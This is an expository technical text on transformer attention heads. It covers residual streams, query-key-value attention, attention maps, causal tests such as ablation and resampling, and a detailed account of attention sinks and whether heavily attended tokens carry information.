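# Attention heads that route information across long reasoning traces

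## How an attention head moves information along a text

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. At each position in a text, the head takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, then adds the result to the model's representation of the current position. Some heads attend mainly to the previous word or those near it, while others attend to words thousands of words earlier.

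Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer a hard question. Researchers have found attention heads in such models that repeatedly attend to the same few sentences of the chain. We need to know what a head does with the positions it attends to before we can tell whether the reasoning depends on those sentences.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. It predicts the next token, appends it to the text, and predicts again. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers), which the model's layers update one after another. Researchers call this running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

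Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the residual stream. They take it as input and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the vector with which the token entered, and Attn and MLP stand for what the heads and the MLP of each layer added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalization.)

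*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel through which every layer passes information to later ones. The stream does no processing itself. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones, whereas a single head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without affecting each other. What a head adds stays in place unless a later component cancels it. The paper studies toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure is part of the transformer architecture at any size.

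Since an MLP acts on one position at a time, only the attention heads carry information from one token to another.

### Queries, keys and values

The version of attention in use today comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built it for machine translation. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position t should attend to position s, the head takes the dot product of the query at t and the key at s. That number, after scaling, is the score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights determine how much of each value vector goes into the output:

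$$\mathrm{score}_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\mathrm{score}_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\mathrm{score}_{t,r}}} \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

In these formulas, d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, A is the attention weight, v is the value vector and o is the weighted sum. A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, maps o back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream.

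Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors give more extreme scores. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position early in training, and the model would learn slowly because very little training signal would pass back through the softmax.

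The softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, and it grows exponentially with that difference. If one score is 3 higher than another, its weight is about 20 times as large.

The sums in the formulas run only over positions up to t. Vaswani's team enforced this restriction with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight is exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the token it is supposed to predict. The restriction also means that later positions cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so software can compute these once and keep them in memory as the KV cache, which grows with the text. It also gives early tokens more chances to receive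 attention, since every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last. Any count of the attention a token receives has to allow for this difference.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares attention to a memory searched by content. The attention weights indicate which addresses match the request, and the values are what those addresses hold. In a trained head, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it takes from them. A head can therefore have a very sharp attention pattern and still copy almost nothing.

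### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose a head can attend to four earlier positions, with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring the current position for simplicity. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to about 61. Dividing each by the total gives the weights in the table. The lengths of the value vectors are made up, and are measured after the output matrix is applied because the vectors are added to the residual stream in that form.

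| Position | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.895 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.016 |

A position's contribution to the output is its attention weight times its value vector. An attention map shows only the weights, so position 1 would stand out and the others would barely be visible. Yet position 2 adds about twice as much to the output as position 1 does, with a twentieth of the weight, and position 3 adds as much as position 1.

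Real models show the same effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the head where the transformed value vectors varied most in length, their lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT's input contains a separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, and many heads give it a great deal of weight. For that token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was high, and the product stayed small. Earlier studies that looked only at weights had reported heavy attention to the separator, but little information came with it. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), which reports a similar bias in GPT-2, gives an example of the opposite case, a small weight on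 a long vector. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for 2, twice what a head could get from putting all its weight on a vector of length 1.

Vector length is a better measure than attention weight, but it also has limits. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. A large addition to the residual stream also has no effect on the answer if no later component uses the part of the stream where it lands.

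### What attention maps look like

An attention map is a square grid with one row for each attending position and one column for each position that can receive attention. The brightness of each cell shows its attention weight. The weights in each row sum to 1, and the causal mask leaves the upper right half blank.

A bright line along the main diagonal means that each token attends to itself or its close neighbors. A parallel line below it, an offset diagonal, means that each token attends to whatever lies a fixed distance back. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) defines the pattern as such a line whose average weight passes a threshold. Lines at distances of 0, 1 or 2 tokens are prominent. Lines at distances above 1,000 also appear but are faint, with average weights of around a thousandth. A vertical stripe means that many later positions attend to the same earlier one,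 however far back it is. Other heads have maps with scattered bright points and no obvious regularity.

These shapes also appear when models reason. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems and sorted its heads by how far back they attend on average (*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*). The 30 percent of heads with the shortest reach produced a sawtooth close to the diagonal, because their attention stayed inside a phrase and jumped further back when a new phrase began. The 30 percent with the longest reach produced vertical stripes.

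Much of this follows from the geometry of queries and keys. Their dot product carries no information about word order, so models have to add it. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as their content. Different parts of the vectors rotate at different speeds. In *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which conditions produce each shape and checked them on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. If a head's queries hardly change from one token to the next, and a slowly rotating part of the vectors dominates the score, the head keeps favoring the same keys, which produces a vertical stripe. If both the queries and the keys stay similar along the text, the score depends mainly on distance, which produces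 a diagonal. In one Qwen head with a strong diagonal, the similarity was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys. Queries that change a lot from token to token produce the scattered maps.

That derivation does not involve value vectors, so a head can meet every condition for a stripe regardless of how much information, if any, the token under the stripe supplies.

### Tests that change something

Researchers can observe attention weights and value vectors, but to find out whether a component or a sentence matters, they have to change it and see what happens to the output.

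Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, so that the experimenter can measure what the model loses. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with the same component's output on another text. Their example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If pasting a component's output from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run moves the prediction from Rome toward Paris, that output carries information about the landmark. Ablation could not show this, because the damage might equally have come from losing other information, such as that the text is in English or is about a place.

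*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests that work on whole sentences in a reasoning trace. Attention suppression keeps the text unchanged but blocks every later token from attending to one sentence, in all layers and heads, and measures how far the model's predictions for those tokens shift. Resampling changes the text and leaves the model's internals alone. The experimenter cuts the trace just before a sentence, lets the model continue from there many times (100 in this paper), and compares the final answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the size of the shift in answers when only replacements with a different meaning are counted. Resampling should not be confused with "resample ablation" in the older literature, which is a form of activation patching and involves no rewriting of text.

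All of these tests have limitations. When an ablation disables a head, other heads sometimes take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so the ablated head looked far less important than it was. Suppression may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Resampling avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate a sentence's direct effect on a later step from its indirect effects through the sentences in between.

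### Long traces, and the question they raise

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works on a problem, before its final answer. Bogdan and colleagues collected 20 of them from DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, on ten hard mathematics questions. The average response had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and every token could draw on all the earlier ones. The model has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads. Excluding the question, a response of average length therefore has almost 9 million attention weights per head and about 17 billion in all. That is too many to inspect directly, which is one reason to average the weights over sentences, since 144 sentences make only about 10,000 pairs. The number of weights grows with the square of the length, as Singh (2026) stresses in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, so a trace twice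 as long has four times as many.

A head also needs a larger score lead to concentrate its attention in a longer text. To put 90 percent of its weight on one token when three others have the same score as one another, it must score that token about 3.3 higher than the others. With 4,207 others, the lead must be about 10.5. Heavy attention to a single token thousands of tokens back therefore indicates that training has made the queries and that token's key match closely, though not necessarily because the token's content is useful.

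A vertical stripe in a trace may mark a step that the reasoning depends on. Some heads in reasoning models, called receiver heads, direct their long-range attention to a few sentences, and a sentence that many later steps draw on should produce such a stripe. But many heads also produce a stripe at the first token of a text, whatever that token is, known as an attention sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call the stripe "computationally ambiguous" because the token may supply useful information, or it may be a safe place for a head to put its weight when it has nothing to add. They tested this mainly in models that process images, where attention runs in both directions, so their results don't show how often each case occurs in a reasoning trace.

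The evidence comes mostly from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, because attention weights are available only to people who can run a model and record its internal values. Little is known about whether the largest commercial models behave the same way. The answer matters to people who monitor models by reading their traces. Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a readable trace helps these people only if its contents match the computation the model performed.

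## Attention sinks: why heads attend to the first token

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning would explain. In most language models the main sink is the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In many models it is the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker with no content of its own. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires that a sink contribute little.

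### Measuring a sink

The simplest measure is the average share of attention that later tokens give to the first one. To compare whole models, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned this average into a count of heads. For a text of T tokens, they computed the average weight that token k receives in each head, then took the fraction of all heads in which it exceeds a threshold ε:

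$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k} \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \text{fraction of heads with } \alpha_k > \epsilon$$

The average includes only positions that can attend to token k, which removes part, but not all, of the advantage the causal mask gives early tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 64-token text would still give the first token an average of 0.074, because the earliest positions have few tokens to attend to. Gu's team set ε at 0.3, about four times that value. They always used texts of the same length, usually 64 tokens, because the metric falls as texts get longer.

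The choice of threshold, ε, greatly changes how many heads count as having a first-token sink. At ε = 0.3, 99 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B have one. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used ε = 0.8 and different prompts on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and counted 46 percent.

### Discovery in a failing cache

In 2019, several groups of researchers noticed heads that attend to tokens with no apparent use. Some called this "null attention", and others described a similar "no-op" in BERT. The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Xiao, Tian and colleagues encountered the phenomenon while trying to make chatbots run for days without filling up their memory. The obvious way to do this is to keep only the most recent part of the KV cache.

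Keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Llama-2-13B, tested on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024, reached a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with newlines raised it only to 5.60, which suggests that the model needed the initial tokens but their content hardly mattered.

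The collapse happens because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head normally gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token, which adds almost nothing to the output. If the cache drops that token, the other weights become five times as large, so the head adds five times as much from the recent tokens as it did in training. The same thing happens in many heads at once. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9, and keeping one initial token repaired the damage. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose above 3,000, and repairing it took about four tokens. Xiao's team suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts have no consistent first token.

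### How the first token becomes a sink

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Barbero's team looked at a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that is useful only after apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector was the shortest of those they plotted, while the apostrophe's was the longest. The head therefore contributes very little most of the time.

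For a head to switch off by attending to a token, that token needs a key that matches almost any query and a value vector close to zero. Several groups have traced how the first token acquires this key and value in Llama and related models.

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while every later token receives an average over several. Averages vary less than the individual vectors, so the first token's output lies unusually far from the average. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in Llama-2-7B with random tokens and found a sharp drop in variance after the first position. When they blocked a token ten places into the text from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. Amplifying the deviation of its attention output from the average also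 produced a sink, but scaling up the whole output vector by the same factor did not.

**An early MLP produces a few very large values.** In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. All four were in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first period or newline. Li, Jiang and colleagues found an MLP neuron in the same model that responds strongly only to the first token and writes to a few coordinates, including 2533.

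Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why nearly any first token develops massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it every time, which turns its vector toward a direction that the MLP strongly amplifies. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely did in other positions. A single input coordinate of this MLP, fixed for each model, may determine whether a token develops them, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The massive activations then stay in the residual stream until MLPs or heads near the end of the model add values of similar size and opposite sign.

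**Normalization makes the first token's key almost constant.** Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. If one or two coordinates are much larger than the rest, rescaling pushes the others close to zero, so the first token's vector, and therefore its key, is nearly the same in every text. Gu's team showed in Llama-3-8B that this key is shorter than those of other tokens but points in almost the same direction as most queries, and this alignment outweighs its shorter length.

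They also found that the first token's value vectors have much smaller norms than average in that model, so heavy attention to it adds little to the residual stream, as with BERT's separator token.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting each to its average over other texts had no measurable effect. The model therefore relies on these activations as constants that don't depend on the text.

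### A worked case: the circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to specific parameters in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and differs from the Llama models in two relevant ways. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token that stands there, and its queries and keys include a learned bias, a constant that is the same for every token. With x for a token's vector, W for the weight matrices and b for the biases, the score between attending position i and earlier position j is, before scaling:

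$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K + b_K)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The two that contain the key bias are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them. One of the remaining terms compares the contents of the two tokens, and the other is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

This term does not depend on i, so a large Δ at position 1 raises the first token's score for every later token, which is what a vertical stripe requires.

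Attention to position 1 is large because of the position vector. When the first-layer MLP processes the vector for position 1, it produces three coordinates that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In later layers, the query bias and the key matrices together give those coordinates a high weight. The team tested this explanation by changing one part at a time on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that the second half of each passage gave to position 1, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

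| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Percent of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 45 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99 |
| Erase the identity of the first token | 0.561 | 100 |
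| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18 |
| Zero the key weights at the three enormous coordinates | 0.367 | 65 |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100 |

Swapping the processed position signals removes the sink entirely, judged against the attention of about 0.034 that position 1 would receive if attention were spread evenly. Erasing the first token's identity has no effect. The position signal causes the sink, but only after the MLP has processed it. This explanation is incomplete, since almost half of the sink remains without the query bias.

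The circuit is also specific to this kind of model. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in ones without position encoding. Gu's team showed a difference between models by filling a text with one repeated token. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell to zero, because averaging identical tokens gives the same token, so every position looks like the first. In GPT2-XL, a larger GPT-2, the share stayed at 62 percent, presumably because the position vectors still marked the first token.

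### Surplus attention

These models develop attention sinks early in training, without being designed to. In a 60-million-parameter Llama-style model that Gu's team trained for 20,000 steps, the sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked a model with the Pythia-410M architecture and found that, as training went on, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers, where the token's hidden state also became unusually large. Later instruction tuning changes little. The share of sink heads in Llama-3-8B was 99.0 percent before it and 98.9 percent after.

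Xiao's team proposed that heads learn during training to put surplus attention on a sink, where it does no harm, when they have no good match. They suggested that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it.

Gu's team tested the idea by giving each head an extra learned key, attached to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 percent of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the model predicted text as well as before. When the team replaced the zero with a long vector, so that attending to the extra key would add a lot to the head's output, the sink moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that heads use the sink because attending to it adds little to their output. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 removed the sink in models of up to a billion parameters.

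Giving a model a dedicated sink does not always stop heads from using the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink replaced the first token as the dominant sink in some heads but not in others. The final design leaves out the learned sink.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero's team argues that a model benefits from having so many heads switched off because sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and repeated blending makes their vectors more alike. A deep model does a lot of this blending when it reads a long text. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares a similar process in graph neural networks to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls and then become a single color.

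The team measured mixing by how strongly a small change to the input vector at position i affects the final vector at position j. They proved an upper bound on this effect for a model with L layers:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Each path leads from i to j with one step per layer, and Ā is the total attention weight on that step across heads, plus a term for staying in place through the residual stream. C is a constant that depends on the model. Weight that goes to the sink is missing from the steps between ordinary tokens, so the products shrink and a change in one word spreads less. (The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although a change in the input would alter them too.)

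Models mix information between tokens more when texts are longer or the models are deeper, so the explanation predicts stronger sinks in both cases. The team trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the length grew, though all the models predicted text about equally well. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above the strict threshold of 0.8 rose from 46 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. Gu's team had found no such trend with size in most model families, but at their threshold of 0.3, nearly every head of Llama-3-8B already counted as a sink head, which left little room for an increase.

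In a more direct test, the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. This result is harder to interpret because removing that token can also break a model. In a model they trained with the token always first, deleting it afterwards cut the share of sink heads from 91 percent to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma relies on the token in the same way, the wider spread may partly result from breaking the model. When they trained a model without a fixed first token, 65 percent of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first.

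### The necessity proof

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that any softmax model that solves a particular task must have a sink. The task is an idealized version of what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence token that has no content, and one later token, at a random position, is the trigger. The content of every other token, including the trigger, is drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the first token. Everywhere else it must output zero.

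The main theorem covers a single attention layer with one head and no MLP, on sequences of at least four tokens with vectors of at least five dimensions. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst-case error is at most η satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$A_{i,1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

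In other words, as the error approaches zero, the attention to the first token approaches 100 percent wherever the output must be zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives some ordinary tokens a fixed share of its weight at positions where the output must be zero. Their contributions can't reliably cancel, because the output must also be zero on shorter sequences with fewer tokens to cancel against. The value matrix must therefore map those tokens to nearly zero. Take two such tokens that differ in one content coordinate, and put each just before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the head's outputs barely do, because both tokens' value vectors are nearly zero. The error therefore cannot be small. The first token's value vector can safely be zero because that token never has to be included in an average.

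The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a near-total sink at one or more non-trigger positions, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink, using attention weights that need not sum to 1. Small trained models behaved as predicted. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink while others had strong ones.

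The theorem covers only this task, so the paper's title is broader than its result. The theorem applies to language models to the extent that their heads work like the apostrophe head, which has a rare trigger and outputs zero by default. It doesn't explain why the sink is at the first position in particular, because the task's only token without content is also its first token.

### Where the explanations conflict

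Most of these accounts answer different questions. The circuits in GPT-2 and Llama show how a model builds a sink. The surplus-attention account and the proof explain why a head needs a way to switch off, and the over-mixing account concerns what the whole network gains when heads do so. Much of the evidence fits both surplus attention and over-mixing, because a head that gives its weight to a near-zero value vector both disposes of its surplus and avoids mixing. The effect of text length favors over-mixing, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who also found that length matters, think sinks help some heads specialize in nearby words.

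Researchers disagree about why the sink lands on the first token. Xiao's team attributed it to the token's visibility, and Li, Jiang and colleagues to its isolation. The blocked token ten places in favors isolation, since it became a sink even though the tokens before it could not attend to it. But isolation doesn't fully explain the sink's position either. When Gu's team trained a model on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second token, which is not isolated. The training data can evidently override the advantage of the first position.

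Another dispute is whether sinks need massive activations. In the ordinary Llama design, the activations come first and the sink follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch to see whether one can occur without the other. An extra normalization step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads barely moved, from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Replacing normalization with a different function cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share to 61 percent. Massive activations are thus one of several ways to build a sink. Head width mattered much more. Only 4 percent of heads had sinks with 8 dimensions per head, compared with 46 percent with 128, perhaps because a wide head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

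The same authors conclude that models do not need sinks, because heads with a suitable gate on their output can do without them. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's result, since that proof covers only heads without such a gate. A gate gives a head another way to output zero, so both results support the idea that heads need some way to switch off.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink that grows with depth in Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention in which earlier work had found no sinks. Because Mamba has no attention weights in the ordinary sense, the paper measures a substitute for them, which may reflect a different effect. If the effect is the same, softmax cannot be the only cause of sinks.

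### How common sinks are

According to the survey by Su's team, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Sinks also occur in BERT and in models that process images, though on other tokens. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but sinks also occur in smaller and larger ones. Gu's team found them in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They also occur in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though evidence from models that large is rare.

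The most detailed count for a single model is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. Oskin (2026) recorded attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 60 percent of all attention, under a broad definition that included the first 64 positions, all newlines and any token that received more than 5 percent of a passage's attention. Their share was highest in layer 2, at 84 percent, and lowest in layers 0 and 13, at 35 to 39 percent.

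Oskin also measured how often each head was practically off, with at least 90 percent of its weight on sinks. The median head was in this state only 3.8 percent of the time, and a quarter of the heads were in it more than 22.6 percent of the time. By the metric of Gu's team, 97 percent of the heads in the same model have a first-token sink. The texts and definitions differ, but the two results are compatible, because a head can give the first token a third of its attention on average and still use the rest for something else.

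About half of that remaining attention went to the current token and the 64 before it. Another 18 percent went to content words further back, and 17 percent to distant function words such as "the" and "of". Few heads specialized. When Oskin sorted this attention into twelve types, such as attending to the previous token, the largest type made up only 23 percent in the median head.

Another test supports the view of the sink as an off position. Oskin moved the attention weight that a head gave to sinks, spreading it evenly over the latest 64 tokens. In the layers tested, this hurt the model's predictions more than removing the head.

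Tokens other than the first can also be sinks. In Mistral-7B, the first newline's vector was 712 times as long as a typical token's and longer than the beginning-of-sequence token's, while later newlines had vectors of ordinary length. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama-2-13B, but in Llama-2-70B they also found them at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Reasoning traces are full of such tokens, so a vertical stripe partway through a trace may also be a sink.

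## Whether a heavily attended token carries information

A vertical stripe in an attention map can arise in two ways. The head may attend heavily to a token with a near-zero value vector, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream, or it may copy one substantial vector from the attended token to many later positions. Fesser and colleagues call the first behavior adaptive NOP (after the "no operation" processor instruction) and the second broadcast. The attention map looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to look at the value vectors and at what the head adds to the residual stream.

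### Definitions and diagnostics

Fesser's team defines a sink in a way that leaves its function open. Position s is an ε-sink for a set of attending positions if each of them gives s at least 1 − ε of its attention. Write o for what the head adds at position i, and v for a value vector after the output matrix. The two behaviors are then:

$$\text{do nothing:}\;\; o_i \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \text{broadcast:}\;\; o_i \approx A_{i,s}\,v_s \;\text{ with } v_s \text{ not small}$$

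The word "adaptive" means that the head does nothing only at some positions and does useful work at others.

A head's output could also be close to zero because several long vectors cancel. The paper proves a lemma that limits this possibility. If the output is never longer than δ and no value vector is longer than V, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other tokens have a combined weight of at most ε, so they can cancel a vector of length at most εV. The sink's contribution therefore cannot exceed δ + εV, and dividing by the sink's weight gives the bound on its value vector. If a head gives 95 percent of its attention to the sink and outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about 5 percent as long as the longest one. At 50 percent, the bound equals V and rules nothing out. Many heads that count as sink heads under the threshold of 0.3 are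 in that range, so researchers have to measure the sink's value vector directly in those heads.

When a head broadcasts, one position dominates and the updates at all the attending positions are multiples of the same vector. The team measures this with the stable rank of the updates, which is the sum of their squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 when all updates lie along a single direction and rises as they spread over more directions. A short value vector indicates that the head is doing nothing, while a value vector of ordinary length with a stable rank near 1 indicates broadcasting.

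### Swapping the value vector

Fesser's team tested these diagnostics on small models trained on tasks the team had designed. In one, a single head received 32 random vectors and had to update some positions and leave others unchanged. It learned to give the first token 99.3 percent of its attention at the positions that needed no update, and 1.2 percent at the rest. The first token's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting that vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.50. The attention weight was therefore high enough to carry a large update, and only the near-zero value vector prevented one.

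In the other task, a two-layer model had to find one particular token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers developed strong stripes, with 93 and 97 percent of attention on the right token. Setting that token's value to zero in either layer badly damaged the output, more so in layer 1. But when the team swapped in the corresponding value from another sequence, only the swap in layer 2 made the output match that sequence's answer. It reduced the error against that answer from 1.91 to 0.23, while the swap in layer 1 reduced it only to 1.87. Zeroing alone would have suggested that both layers were delivering the token's content.

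The team then examined DINOv2, a family of models that process images as a grid of patches. In the largest version, the sinks formed two clusters. In the first, found in the early and middle layers, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the ordinary length. In the second, found in the deeper layers, it had ordinary length and the updates had a stable rank of about 1. Setting the value vector to zero had little effect in the first cluster but a large effect in the second.

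However, broadcast sinks did not necessarily send information about the image. Giving a broadcast sink the value vector from a different image changed the model's final representations much less than inserting an ordinary value did. These heads mostly added the same vector whatever the image showed. A token can therefore receive heavy attention, have a long value vector and send a large update everywhere, yet carry hardly any information about the input. The closest thing to a decisive test is to swap in the value from another input and check whether the output changes accordingly.

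### Why the first token is nearly empty

In those image models, every token can attend to every other, but a language model's causal mask prevents the first token's value vector from depending on later tokens. If the text always starts with the same marker, that vector is constant and so carries no information about the rest of the text.

In ordinary language models, the first token's value vector is very short, and Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that setting it to zero barely reduced performance. This is good evidence that first-token sinks in these models carry no useful information, because zeroing the value leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

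When the text begins with an ordinary word, massive activations remove most of the word's identity. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Sun, Canziani and colleagues describes how. For the few coordinates k that become enormous, the MLP that creates them computes approximately

$$\mathrm{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where h is the token's normalized vector, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. In Llama-2-7B, all the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions. They appear in the second layer and disappear in the 31st of 32.

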